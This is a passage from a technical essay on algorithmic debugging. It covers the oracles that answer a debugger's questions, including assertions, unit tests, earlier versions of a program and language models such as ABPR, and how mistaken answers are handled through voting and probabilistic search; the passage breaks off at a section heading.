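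MacLarty had given three reasons in 2005: most debuggers supported only part of a language, could not handle large runs, and did too little to make their questions easier. The 2017 survey gives scale as the main reason developers abandoned debuggers such as Buddha and Hat-Delta. By then, researchers had found ways to store large trees, but most tools were still academic prototypes, and most of the languages they supported had few users outside universities.

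The survey also lists complaints from users. In many debuggers, programmers can only answer the questions they are asked, so they can't go straight to a call they suspect. They must also switch from their usual debugger to a separate tool, which reports a whole routine that they still have to search for the bug. Caballero and colleagues cite no user study for these complaints. Drabent gives a more basic explanation, which is that programmers who don't know what a routine should do with a given input can't answer the question in any interface.

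Caballero and colleagues recommend building algorithmic debugging into the tools programmers already use. The user should be able to explore the tree freely, mark code as trusted, save a session and switch to ordinary step-by-step debugging. They also suggest combining the method with breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen line. The debugger would search the part of the tree built before the pause and, if it found no fault, let the program run to the next breakpoint.

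Some tools already worked this way. In Mercury, a user can leave a question, step through the code in the ordinary debugger and then return to the same question. HDJ, the Eclipse plugin, had combined the two since 2013. The survey still described the technique as outside the mainstream four years later, and HDJ was not among the four tools for which Coeurjoly Lechuga found newer versions in 2022. One academic plugin is weak evidence, but it suggests that integration alone may not be enough to make the technique mainstream.

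MacLarty's sessions are the most detailed evidence of how programmers use such a debugger. They involved real bugs in large programs. In the 1,800-line case, the user didn't know the code and relied on routine names, comments and the knowledge that the optimisation should have changed nothing. But the users were MacLarty and another member of the Mercury group, and MacLarty repeated sessions with other strategies only after finding the bugs. The repeats therefore show how many questions each strategy requires and how long those questions are, but not how much time it would save someone who hadn't already found the bug.

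A controlled study would give comparable programmers the same unfamiliar bugs, let only some of them use the debugger, and measure how long each took. MacLarty's thesis contains no such experiment, and the sessions Silva and Insa used to compare strategies were simulated, without human participants. MacLarty cites Mark Weiser's 1982 research as evidence that programmers benefit from knowing where a value came from. That research supports the idea behind tracking but predates the debuggers that use it.

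## Letting specifications, tests and language models answer

A debugger can answer some of its own questions if someone has already recorded what the program should do. The simplest record is a list of the programmer's earlier answers. *Debugging meets testing in Erlang* (Tamarit, Riesco and colleagues, 2016) describes a faulty Fibonacci function that returns 2 for `fib(1)` instead of 1. Running `fib(4)` produces nine nodes but only five different questions, because some calls are repeated. One "no" to `fib(1) = 2` answers the question for all three nodes where that call appears.

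The debugger can also keep the answers for later sessions. Caballero and colleagues advise caution, because different routines may have the same name, and an answer about one may not hold for another. Stored answers help only with calls somebody has already judged. For other calls, the debugger needs a more general description of the right results.

### Assertions

In *Algorithmic Debugging with Assertions*, Drabent, Nadjm-Tehrani and Maluszynski (1988) let the programmer answer "yes" or "no" or state a formal property that a routine's results should have. The debugger can then use that property to answer later questions.

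Take the insertion sort with the reversed comparison, and suppose the programmer asserts that inserting an element into an ascending list gives an ascending list. The tree contains five calls to `insert`:

| Call | What the assertion settles |
|---|---|
| `insert(3, []) = [3]` | nothing, because the result is ascending |
| `insert(1, []) = [1]` | nothing, because the result is ascending |
| `insert(1, [3]) = [3, 1]` | invalid |
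| `insert(2, [1]) = [2, 1]` | invalid |
| `insert(2, [3, 1]) = [3, 2, 1]` | nothing, because `[3, 1]` is not ascending |

The call `insert(2, [1])` has no children, so it is a buggy node. One assertion has replaced all six questions of the original session.

This worked because the debugger only had to refute a result. The assertion cannot confirm one, because a list can be in ascending order and still be the wrong result. Tamarit and colleagues debug a quicksort that returns `[1, 7]` for `[7, 8, 1]`, which is in order but missing the 8. As Caballero and colleagues point out, a property can mark nodes valid only if it rules out every wrong result. For sorting, it must also require the result to have the same elements as the input.

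An assertion about order alone will therefore often leave a session unfinished, because a node can be identified as buggy only once its children are confirmed valid. If the tree had contained only the other invalid call, `insert(1, [3])`, a person would still have had to confirm its child, `insert(1, []) = [1]`.

A written specification must also cover calls whose result the programmer never decided, such as `insert(2, [3, 1])`. Drabent proposes two specifications, one of the results a program must return and one of those it may return. For ascending lists, both contain exactly the correct insertions. For other lists, the first requires no results and the second allows any. A debugger looking for a wrong result uses the second, so it accepts `insert(2, [3, 1]) = [3, 2, 1]` and searches elsewhere. A debugger looking for a missing result uses the first. Drabent prefers this to the answer "inadmissible",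 which depends on what calls the program should make as well as what results are right.

Some assertions concern the order of events, which no single result shows. Auguston, in *Assertion checker for the C programming language*, records the run of a C program as a set of events and checks assertions about it. For example, one assertion states that a program for splitting text into words and symbols always alternates calls to `get_token` and `print_token`. The tool reports whether the run satisfies the assertion, but it does not search a tree for the cause.

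### Tests

A unit test gives the result a routine should return for one particular input. It can either confirm or refute a node, but only if the node has exactly that input.

Tamarit and colleagues show how EDD, the Erlang debugger, uses such tests. Their quicksort has two faults. The main routine, `qs`, puts the larger elements before the smaller ones, and `partition`, which splits the list, loses the larger elements. The programmer has written tests of `qs` for the inputs `[]`, `[1]`, `[7, 1]` and `[7, 8, 1]`. The test for `[7, 1]` fails. The top of its tree looks like this, leaving out the comparison function that `qs` and `partition` also receive:

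```
qs([7, 1]) = [7, 1]                  invalid: the test expects [1, 7]
├─ partition(7, [1]) = {[1], []}     no test
│  ├─ leq(1, 7) = true               no test
│  └─ partition(7, []) = {[], []}    no test
├─ qs([]) = []                       valid: the test expects []
└─ qs([1]) = [1]                     valid: the test expects [1]
```

EDD asks only whether splitting `[1]` around 7 should put 1 in the first group and nothing in the second. The programmer says yes. That leaves the root as the buggy node, and EDD reports the clause that joins the two groups in the wrong order. It also saves the answer as a new test.

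After the programmer repairs this clause, `qs([7, 8, 1])` returns `[1, 7]`, so another test fails. With the old tests and the new one, EDD has only two nodes beneath the root left to ask about. The programmer rejects `partition(7, [8, 1]) = {[1], []}`, enters the right result, `{[1], [8]}`, and marks the comparison function as trusted. EDD then reports the clause that loses the 8. Finding both faults took three questions, and each answer became a test.

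All three questions were about the routines that `qs` calls, because the programmer had tested only `qs` itself. Better tests would not remove all of the approach's limits. Tamarit and colleagues restrict it to functions that always return the same result for the same arguments, which excludes functions that read input from outside the program. They also warn that a mistaken answer ends up in the test suite.

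In 1992, Fritzson and colleagues proposed a way to make tests cover more calls. The programmer classifies inputs by properties such as the length of a list and the type of its elements, then tests an example of each combination. For each call, the debugger looks up the matching combination in a database of test results. It can then judge calls that nobody has tested, but a passed test no longer proves that the result is right. The faulty insertion sort sorts `[2, 2]` correctly, so if that was the example tested for all lists of two numbers, the debugger will also accept `sort([1, 3]) = [3, 1]`. Finer categories reduce this risk, but Caballero and colleagues note that there are soon too many combinations to test.

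Of the 14 debuggers in a 2017 survey, only EDD used test cases as an oracle. Coeurjoly Lechuga later added this feature to the C++ debugger DDC. *A unified framework for declarative debugging and testing* (Caballero, 2020) describes a general version for Erlang, Java and SQL that keeps the guarantee of finding a buggy node, although the experiments cover only Erlang. According to its documentation, *Erlang Declarative Debugger*, EDD can also read tests written for PropEr, a tool that checks properties on randomly generated inputs. Like an assertion, such a property can confirm a result only if it rules out every wrong one.

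### An earlier version of the program

A programmer who replaces a slow but correct sorting routine with a faster one already has a complete oracle for sorting. The debugger can run the old routine on the inputs in a node and compare the results to confirm or refute any call to the new one, including calls that nobody thought to test. Two debuggers in the survey offered this option.

The old program can't be used to check routines it doesn't contain. If it used insertion sort and the new one uses quicksort, the debugger can compare their sorted lists but has nothing to compare with the results of `partition`. A person also has to judge any behaviour that the programmer changed on purpose. If both versions contain the same fault, their wrong results will match and the debugger will accept them as correct.

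### Checking the rules without a failed run

Unlike all the methods so far, *abstract diagnosis* does not need a symptom to start from. The programmer specifies in advance what the routines should do, and a tool checks each rule of the program against the specification. Meo (1996), in *Proving Properties of Logic Programs by Abstract Diagnosis*, presents it as an extension of declarative diagnosis. Bacci and Comini, in *Abstract Diagnosis of First Order Functional Logic Programs*, adapt it to the family of languages that includes Curry.

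The check applies the idea of a buggy node to the code itself. The tool works out what a rule would return if every routine it calls behaved as specified. If the specification forbids that result, the rule is wrong. If the specification requires a result that no rule produces, the program is incomplete.

One of the faulty sorting programs from the comparison of strategies contains this rule, which loses the element `y`:

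```
insert x (y:ys) | otherwise = insert x ys
```

Suppose the specification says only that `insert` returns a list one element longer than the one it receives. If `ys` has n elements, the call on the right should return a list of n + 1 elements. But the list on the left, `y:ys`, has n + 1 elements, so the rule should return a list of n + 2. The rule is therefore wrong, and the tool can detect this before anyone runs the program.

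The specification mentions only lengths because no tool can go through every possible list. This simplification, called an abstraction, shortens the specification but hides some faults, such as a reversed comparison, which doesn't change the length of the result. Bacci and Comini also try a more detailed abstraction that describes values exactly down to a chosen depth. They acknowledge that these specifications tend to be large and scale badly as the depth increases.

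Bacci and Comini's abstract diagnosis method accepts partial specifications and even partial programs, but it can find only the faults that the specification covers. The programmer still has to write the specification first, whereas in an algorithmic debugging session they only have to recognise whether a few particular results are right.

### Language models that judge intermediate results

Each of these oracles requires a person to have written a property, a test or a correct program. A language model can often infer what a routine should do from its name, its comments and a description of the task.

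Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a program about connections between points. Point a leads to b, b to c, and c to d, so `reachable(a, d)` should be true. But the program defines `reachable` as a connection of one or two steps, so it can't derive this. Every step follows the code correctly, so finding the error requires knowing what "reachable" means. A language model can use that meaning to identify the fix, which is for the second rule to call `reachable` again instead of looking one step further.

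Two systems from 2024 already used language models to check the intermediate steps of a computation. LDB runs a program on a failed test and divides the run into *basic blocks*, short stretches of code without branches. It records the variables' values before and after each block, and a model judges from them whether the block does what the task requires. MGDebugger divides the code into a hierarchy of small functions and works from the bottom up. For each function, a model derives test cases from the whole program's tests, simulates the execution to track variables' values, and repairs the function if it fails. This bottom-up order resembles Shapiro's procedure for wrong results, but MGDebugger's hierarchy consists of functions in the code rather than calls from a particular run.

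Newer systems, such as the call recorder by Xiang and colleagues, give the model a fuller record. ABPR (Abduction-Based Procedural Refinement), by Qiu and colleagues, stays closer to Shapiro's method by giving the model a computation tree and the rules for searching it.

### How ABPR repairs a program

Qiu and colleagues test ABPR mainly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two to five examples of an input grid and the output grid that results from it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. ABPR proceeds as follows:

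1. The model studies the examples and writes a Prolog program to turn the inputs into the outputs.
2. ABPR runs the program on the examples. If all the outputs are right, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, a meta-interpreter runs the program again and records its computation tree.
4. The model receives the tree, the expected and actual grids, a list of the cells that differ, and earlier attempts. Its instructions are to search the tree from the top down for a buggy node.
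5. The model writes a new program, and ABPR goes back to the second step, for up to nine rounds of repair.

ABPR runs eight of these searches in parallel because a model can respond differently to the same tree each time. A vote then selects two of the resulting programs. The puzzle counts as solved if either gives the right output for the new input, a measure called Pass@2.

On these puzzles, the model is given the whole tree at once and does not have to answer separately about each node. It may follow the rules or find the fault by reading the code and comparing the grids. Qiu and colleagues describe the repairs as local changes to suspect clauses, but they instruct the model to return a complete program, so it can rewrite any amount of the code.

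The tree can also omit the faulty step. Prolog programs use `findall` to collect all the solutions to a condition. In the code that Qiu and colleagues print, the meta-interpreter records each `findall` as a single node without children. One of their sample programs uses `findall` with a routine called `shapes_above` to collect the shapes above certain bars in the grid. If that routine were faulty, the tree would show a wrong list of shapes with nothing beneath it, and the model would have to look for the cause in the code.

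Intermediate results are also harder to judge in a program for an ARC puzzle than in an ordinary program, because the model isn't told what the program is supposed to do. The examples show only which final grids are right, so the model has to guess the rule to judge an intermediate result.

In one puzzle, the grid contains a pattern and markers that determine how many copies of it the output should have. The first program calculated a position for a copy from every column that contained part of a marker. The second counted each connected marker as one object and made one copy for each. The routine that calculated the positions may have correctly implemented the rule the model was using when it wrote the first program. To reject the routine's results, the model had to revise that rule.

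### What the scores measure

Qiu and colleagues used the 120 puzzles of the public evaluation set. For Google's two Gemini models, they also tried repair with ordinary feedback, which included the wrong outputs and error messages but no tree.

| Model | First attempt | Repair with ordinary feedback | Repair with ABPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 34.03% | 49.17% | 56.67% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 31.11% | 43.33% | 53.33% |
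| GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 8.33% | not reported | 30.00% |
| GPT-5.5 xHigh | 85.00% | not reported | 98.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.75% | not reported | 5.00% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.83% | not reported | 2.50% |

The tree raised the scores of both Gemini models, by 7.5 percentage points (nine puzzles) for Flash and 10 points (twelve puzzles) for Pro. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the scores typically varied by only about one point when Qiu and colleagues repeated the ABPR runs.

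They also write that the gains come mainly from the trees rather than from ordinary feedback, but their figures show the opposite. Ordinary feedback accounts for about 15 of the 23 points that Flash gained and 12 of the 22 that Pro gained. The model also receives the search rules along with the tree, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. A run with the tree but without the rules would show whether Shapiro's method matters or whether the model just benefits from more information about what the program did.

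GPT-5.5 solved 118 of the 120 puzzles with ABPR, compared with 102 at the first attempt. There was no comparison run with ordinary feedback, so it is unclear how many of the 16 additional solutions were due to the tree. The puzzles are also public, so some may have been in the model's training data.

ABPR's advantage looks much larger on two other sets of 500 puzzles each, in which a program has to fill in a hidden entry of a matrix. These tests used Qwen3-Coder, with at most two rounds of repair and five oracle questions per puzzle. With ABPR, Prolog programs went from 39.6% under ordinary feedback to 88.6% on the first set, and from 34.0% to 93.6% on the second. But Python programs reached 81.6% and 88.6% on the two sets with ordinary feedback alone. Much of the tree's benefit may therefore have been help with Prolog, which the model handled far worse than Python.

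These scores all count puzzles for which a repaired program produced the right output, so they don't measure how well a model performs as an oracle. A model could misjudge several nodes and still write a correct program, or find the buggy node and then fail to repair it. Even for the matrix puzzles, where the model was asked a limited number of questions, Qiu and colleagues do not report how many it answered correctly.

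### Could the model have written the program correctly?

Using a language model as the oracle may be circular. An oracle needs the intended subresults, and a model that can supply them all might have written a correct program. If the model misinterprets the task, the same error may affect both the program it writes and its judgement of the results.

However, the same objection would apply to programmers, who often debug their own code. Whoever wrote `x >= items[0]` in the insertion sort can still see that inserting 1 into `[3]` should not give `[3, 1]`. The programmer can answer the question by considering only one list, with all the values filled in, without having to find a rule that works for every list, as writing the routine requires.

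Some results are also easier to check than to produce. A program can check a sorted list without being able to sort, by comparing neighbouring elements and making sure that none are missing or extra. But if a routine returns the shortest route through a hundred cities, an oracle can quickly add up the distances, yet it has no comparably quick way to confirm that no shorter route exists.

Qiu and colleagues base ABPR on the view that checking a single step is much easier than producing a whole solution. They cite research on mathematics problems and on models that criticise written answers in support. Their own experiments provide evidence closer to debugging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about six of the 120 ARC puzzles when it wrote programs and repaired them with ABPR. When it instead repaired programs by Gemini-3-Pro, the share of solved puzzles rose from 27.92% to 42.92%, a gain of 18 puzzles.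 At least twelve of these must have been ones Claude had not solved when starting from its own programs.

Claude could therefore repair programs that it had failed to write. This weakens the circularity objection, but it doesn't show that Claude judged the nodes correctly. Claude also saw the expected outputs and could try again after each failure. Qiu and colleagues did not have it repair the same programs without the tree.

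Other results fit the objection better. Claude and Qwen3-Max gained less than two points each from repairing their own programs. Qiu and colleagues conclude that ABPR works best when the first program is already close to the right rule. If a model has not found even an approximate version of the rule, a detailed record of its wrong program may not help it do so.

Researchers could test the oracle separately from the repair. They could take correct programs, introduce faults, and use the original versions to mark every node in the resulting trees as valid or invalid. They could then ask a model about one node at a time, and have it write the same routines from descriptions. If checking is easier than writing, the model should identify wrong results even from routines it cannot write correctly.

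## What happens when an answer is mistaken

The proof that the search ends at a buggy node assumes an oracle that never makes mistakes. In *Algorithmic Debugging for Lazy Functional Languages*, Nilsson and Fritzson (1994) say that their debugger finds the faulty function "given correct answers from the user". *First, Debug the Test Oracle* (2015) notes that people still judge many results by hand or write the checks themselves, so the risk of wrong verdicts is high. In its experiments, wrong verdicts made automatic methods for locating faults much less effective.

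### What each kind of mistake does

The oracle can call an invalid node valid or a valid node invalid. A small Haskell program adapted from Chitil, Runciman and Wallace, in *Tracing and Debugging of Lazy Functional Programs*, illustrates both. It should return the first and last elements of the list `[8, 9]`:

```
main = (head items, last items)
  where items = [4*2, 3+6]

head (first:rest) = first

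last (first:rest) = last rest
last [only]       = only
```

Haskell tries the equations for `last` in order. The first matches any list that has at least one element, so the program never reaches the second. It keeps shortening the list until nothing is left and then stops with an error, which the debugger displays as ⊥:

```
main = (8, ⊥)              invalid
├─ 4*2 = 8                 valid
├─ head [8, ?] = 8         valid
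└─ last [8, ?] = ⊥         invalid
   └─ last [?] = ⊥         invalid: the buggy node
      └─ last [] = ⊥       valid
```

The bottom node is valid because an empty list has no last element.

Suppose the programmer mistakenly accepts `last [8, ?] = ⊥`. The debugger discards this call and everything beneath it, including the fault. Only `main` and two correct calls remain, so the debugger reports `main`, whose code is fine.

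Suppose the programmer answers correctly until the last question, then rejects `last [] = ⊥` because an error looks like a wrong result. The debugger then reports that step as faulty, although it worked correctly. The programmer might respond by making `last []` return 0. The program would then return `(8, 0)` instead of `(8, 9)`, and the original fault would remain.

A mistake can also be harmless. If the programmer wrongly accepts `last [?] = ⊥`, the debugger reports its parent, `last [8, ?]`, instead of the buggy node. Both used the same faulty equation, so the programmer still ends up at the right line.

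Skipping questions can have the same effect as answering one incorrectly. One program that Chitil and colleagues tested defined 35 constants, and the Haskell debugger Freja asked about all of them before it reached `main`. The user could start at `main` instead, but Freja then treated all 35 as correct and could report the wrong location if one was wrong. In programs with several faults, Freja sometimes led the user to a different fault from the one that had caused the symptom. Chitil and colleagues note that the user could redirect Freja by deliberately giving wrong answers, but risked ending up in an irrelevant part of the tree.

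### Undoing and revising answers

The simplest remedy is an undo command. A 2005 patch for Mercury's debugger, which MacLarty posted for review, includes one that resets the session to its state before the last answer. Caballero and colleagues call it surprising that most debuggers lack this feature, but their comparison lists it in 12 of 14 debuggers (their summary gives the number as ten). Undo works well when the user notices a mistake immediately, but going back to an early mistake at the end of the session also discards every answer given since.

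The debugger Freja lets the user answer "maybe yes" or "maybe no". It treats these answers as "yes" and "no" but records that the user was unsure, and it returns to them if the search fails.

A session in Nilsson (2001), *How to look busy while being as lazy as ever*, includes a question for which such an answer would be useful. The program sorts the values at the tips of a tree, but stops with an error because one value depends on itself. The sixth of nine questions concerns a routine that takes the first value from a sorted list and puts it at a tip. The routine received ⊥ instead of a list and returned ⊥ at the tip. The result looks wrong, but the correct answer is "yes" because the routine could not have done anything else with that input. Answering "no" would have directed the debugger to the rule for tips, which is correct, when the fault was in the rule for branches.

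Mark Brown proposed a more selective remedy for Mercury in 2002. Brown thought the debugger's biggest drawback was that every answer had to be correct, because one mistake usually meant starting again. The proposal lets the user reject the debugger's report. The debugger then repeats the questions that led directly to that report, and for each one the user can press return to keep the old answer or enter a new one.

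Those questions concern only the reported node and its children. If the debugger reports a node that isn't buggy, at least one of the answers to them must be wrong, however long the session was and however many mistakes it contained. In the example above, the programmer who rejected `last [] = ⊥` would see a report about a call for which the program has no equation. After rejecting the report, they would have to change only one answer. The debugger would then go back to `last [?]`, the call they had rejected before that, and correctly report it.

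Brown's main argument was that users can reasonably answer quickly when mistakes are easy to correct. A user may be 90% sure that a large data structure has nothing to do with the bug, but need a long time to check all of it. If a mistake would mean answering only a few questions again, it's often better to answer without checking.

The user still has to recognise that the report is wrong. They can notice this by finding nothing to fix in the reported code, or by seeing the same symptom when they run the program again after a repair. But a user who misunderstood what a routine should do may change correct code and believe they have improved it.

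### How quickly mistakes add up

The 27-node tree from the comparison of strategies has one buggy node, `sum2 3 = 2`. In such a tree, the only invalid nodes are the buggy node and those on the path above it. Accepting any of them makes the debugger discard the subtree that contains the fault, and rejecting any other node makes it keep a subtree that doesn't contain the fault. The session therefore reaches the buggy node only if every answer is right.

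If the oracle answers each question correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a session of q questions contains no mistake with probability 0.9^q. This is 53% for the six questions of divide-and-query, 28% for the twelve of top-down search and 14% for the nineteen of single stepping. The oracle would need to be right 98.3% of the time over six questions, or 99.4% over nineteen, for 90% of sessions to contain no mistake.

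Asking fewer questions is not always safer, though, because the choice of questions also affects how often the oracle is right. The chance of answering twelve questions without a mistake at 95% accuracy is 54%, about the same as for six questions at 90% accuracy. Top-down search with twelve questions could therefore match divide-and-query with six if its questions were easy enough to halve the error rate.

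In *Fault localization in the light of faulty user input*, Hofer and Wotawa (2015) make a similar calculation for spreadsheets, where the user marks cell values as right or wrong. With an error rate of 3% to 5%, the user has a 26% to 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten cells. They conclude that nobody evaluating fault-finding tools for spreadsheets and similar software should assume that users are perfect.

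Programmers can evidently answer more than 90% of questions correctly. Chitil and colleagues had programmers plant errors in programs of 100 to 900 lines and had others look for them with Freja and two other tools. Finding an error in the largest program took between 10 and 30 questions in Freja. At 90% accuracy, only 4% of 30-question sessions would be free of mistakes, yet the programmers found every error. They may have corrected some of their answers, and each program's author had explained to them how it worked.

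The calculation also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across sessions. A programmer who has misunderstood one routine may get every question about it wrong and all the others right. Mistakes then cluster in a few sessions, so the share of sessions without a mistake is higher than 0.9^q.

### Taking a vote on each question

A debugger could ask each question several times and go with the majority. If each answer is right 90% of the time and mistakes are independent, at least two of three answers are right with probability

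0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%.

The last three columns of the table give the chance that all the majority verdicts in a session are right:

| Answers per question | Majority is right | 6 questions | 12 questions | 19 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 53% | 28% | 14% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 84% | 71% | 58% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 98% | 97% | 95% |

Collecting five answers per question raises the success rate of a six-question session from 53% to 95%, but requires up to 30 answers. The debugger needs fewer if it stops asking a question as soon as three answers agree, which takes 3.3 answers per question on average, or about 20 for the session. Longer sessions need more answers per question to reach the same reliability.

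If the debugger collects several answers to each question and takes a majority vote, most of the extra answers go to questions that were answered correctly the first time. The debugger also treats the majority answer as certain, so if that answer is wrong, it still discards the part of the computation that contains the fault.

### Keeping a probability for every node

The debugger can avoid discarding nodes by keeping, for each one, the probability that the fault is there. After each answer, it multiplies the probabilities of the nodes that fit the answer by 0.9 and the rest by 0.1, then rescales them all to add up to one. It then asks about the subtree whose total probability is closest to half.

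On the 27-node tree, every node starts at 1/27. These are the nodes that matter at first:

```
computs 3 = (9,9,8)          invalid
├─ comput1 3 = 9             valid, subtree of 2
├─ comput2 3 = 9             valid, subtree of 9
└─ comput3 3 = 8             invalid, subtree of 9, contains the fault
```

1. The debugger asks about `comput2`, and the oracle correctly answers "valid". The probability of a fault in that subtree falls from 33% to 5%.
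2. The debugger asks about `comput3`, and the oracle mistakenly answers "valid". The probability for this subtree falls from 47% to 9%.
3. The debugger asks about `computs`, and the oracle correctly answers "invalid". The probability for the `comput3` subtree rises to 18%.
4. The debugger asks about `comput1`, and the oracle correctly answers "valid". The probability for the `comput3` subtree rises to 26%.

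`comput2` and `comput3` are now tied for the next question. If the debugger asks about `comput3` again and gets the right answer, the probability of a fault in its subtree rises to 76%. An ordinary debugger would have discarded the subtree after the second answer and reported `computs`, whose code is correct.

*Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* traces the problem of searching with sometimes mistaken answers to Alfréd Rényi and to Stanisław Ulam, who restated it as a game in which one player asks questions and the other sometimes lies. Michael Horstein analysed the rule of always splitting the probability in half as a way to send a number over an unreliable channel. Feige and colleagues used extra questions to let the search back out of a wrong branch. Karp and Kleinberg proved a lower limit on the number of questions noisy binary search needs, and Ben-Or and Hassidim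 found an algorithm that matches it.

The limit follows from how much information an answer can carry. Picking out one of n equally likely nodes takes log₂ n bits. A reliable yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, and an answer that is wrong with probability p provides at most 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the *binary entropy*. It is zero if the oracle never errs and one if the answers are coin tosses, which provide no information. The search therefore needs at least about

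log₂ n / (1 − H(p))

questions to find the fault reliably. For p = 0.1, H is 0.469, so each answer provides at most 0.531 bits. Finding one of 27 nodes takes 4.75 bits, or about nine questions. Voting needed about 20 answers for a 95% chance of success.

Nine questions is a lower bound, and a debugger may not be able to reach it on this tree. Even with a perfect oracle, no strategy can guarantee fewer than six questions here, although five yes-or-no answers could carry the required 4.75 bits. For long chains, Ben-Or and Hassidim's algorithm comes close to the lower bound. In *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs*, Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal prove a similar result for any connected undirected graph, but their oracle gives more informative answers. It says whether the queried node is the target and, if not, which neighbour leads towards the target. A debugger learns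 only whether the fault is in the node's subtree. If all answers were correct, one question to their oracle would be enough in a star with 99 leaves, but a debugger might need 99.

The details of noisy binary search are easy to get wrong. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021), whose algorithm also keeps a weight for every node, points out two flaws in the previous leading algorithm.

### A debugger that treats answers as evidence

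*Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents Enlighten, a Java debugger that applies part of this idea. Enlighten gives every statement a suspicion score based on how many failing and passing tests executed it, then asks the user about a call that produced a suspicious value. If the user says the value is correct, Enlighten adds an artificial passing test covering the statements that produced it. This lowers their scores but does not rule them out as the source of the fault.

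Li and colleagues tested how mistaken answers affect Enlighten, using 1,807 faults and a simulated user that compared each value with the one from a correct version of the program. They then made the simulated user accept wrong values some of the time. At an error rate of 5%, sessions needed 6% more questions on average. At 30%, they needed 43% more, but Enlighten still located the fault in over 99.8% of cases.

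An ordinary debugger would do much worse, but the figure somewhat overstates how well Enlighten handles mistaken answers. A simulated session counted as successful once Enlighten asked about a wrong value that the faulty code had just produced, whether or not a real user would have recognised the value as wrong. Li and colleagues also left the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct value, for future work because they considered it less likely, but Enlighten is more vulnerable to it. When the user rejects a call's result, Enlighten restricts the search to the code that ran during that call, just as an ordinary debugger restricts it to a subtree.

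### When the same mistake comes back

Both voting and the probability method assume that repeated answers are independent, meaning that a mistake in the first answer doesn't make a mistake in the second more likely. This is doubtful for people, who usually remember what they said. Many debuggers also store answers and never repeat a question, so they apply a mistaken answer to every identical call.

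Suppose an oracle is wrong about 10% of nodes and gives the same answer about a node every time. Voting over a hundred answers per question then leaves the chance of a correct six-question session at 53%. If the oracle is always wrong about 5% of nodes and its other mistakes are random, five votes per question raise the chance from 53% to 73%. No number of votes can raise it above 74%, because the session still fails if any question is about a node that the oracle always gets wrong.

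The probability method can do even more harm in this situation. With an assumed accuracy of 90%, each answer changes the odds by a factor of nine, so three identical answers change them by a factor of 729. If the second and third answers only repeat the first, they add no information, and the debugger assigns near-certainty to a conclusion on the evidence of one answer.

Language models make it easy to collect many answers, either by asking one model repeatedly or by asking several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It found that their errors are correlated, and substantially more so if the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. A group of more accurate models may therefore give less independent answers, although each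 model makes fewer mistakes.

That measure doesn't translate directly to debugging. A question about whether a node is valid has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. A more useful measure is whether they are wrong about the same nodes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge, on grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when more effort went into their answers. A decision model from another vendor showed similar patterns, and passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains.

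That comparison counts disagreements with human graders as errors, so some may reflect unclear criteria or differences among the graders. The judges may also share tendencies from their training or read the criteria too literally. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* could not separate these causes. Several of them would have the same effect in a debugger, because a second judge that misreads a routine's description in the same way as the first will approve the same wrong results.

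Both studies concern different judges, not one model asked repeatedly. A model presumably agrees with itself at least as often as with another model from the same developer. Its answers vary somewhat from run to run, which is why Qiu and colleagues ran eight repair searches in parallel. Asking the same model again can therefore remove some random errors, but it cannot be expected to correct a mistaken idea of what the routine should do.

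Before relying on votes, a debugger could test how well they correct the model's mistakes. It could ask the model several times about each node in a set with known verdicts, then count the mistakes that remain after voting. If most remain, further answers from the same model are of little use, and the debugger needs evidence whose errors have different causes, such as a test or an earlier version of the program.

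## Checking the steps of a written chain of reasoning

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out one step after another. If the answer is wrong, a judge can look for the first faulty step without rerunning anything. This is the simplest kind of AI work to debug because the steps form a single sequence.

An example comes from PRM800K, a collection of such solutions with human verdicts on their steps, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*. The problem asks for the largest number that divides both 200,000 and 20!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model's solution has 16 steps, shortened here:

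```
 1-2   Factor both numbers into primes.
 3     200,000 = 2^5 × 10^4 = 2^9 × 5^4                     wrong
 4-12  Count how often each prime divides 20!.              correct
13     20! = 2^18 × 3^8 × 5^4 × 7^2 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19     correct
14     Take the lowest power of each shared prime.          correct
15     The lowest powers are 2^9 and 5^4.                   false, because of step 3
16     The answer is 2^9 × 5^4 = 320,000.                   false, because of step 3
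```

Step 3 should say 2^6 × 5^5, which would make the answer 2^6 × 5^4, or 40,000.

### What to ask about a step

Unlike a call in a computation tree, a step in a written solution can rely on any earlier step, often without naming it. A debugger can therefore ask different questions about the same point in the solution:

- Does the step follow from what came before? Step 15 does, because it combines steps 3, 13 and 14 correctly.
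- Is the claim true? The claim in step 15 is false.
- Is the whole *prefix* correct, meaning everything up to that point? The prefix that ends at step 13 is not, although step 13 is true.

After the first error in a solution, it can be debatable whether later steps are correct. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. Because of this ambiguity, it asks judges only for the earliest error.

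If the debugger had a record of which steps each claim relied on, it could search the claims as a tree. Step 16 is false, but it relies on step 15, which is also false. Step 15 relies on steps 3, 13 and 14, of which only step 3 is false. Step 3 relies on no other false claim, so it is the buggy node. Without a record of these dependencies, the debugger can build a chain of prefixes, where each prefix's only child is the prefix one step shorter. The buggy node is then the shortest incorrect prefix, and its last step is the first error.

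### Halving the line

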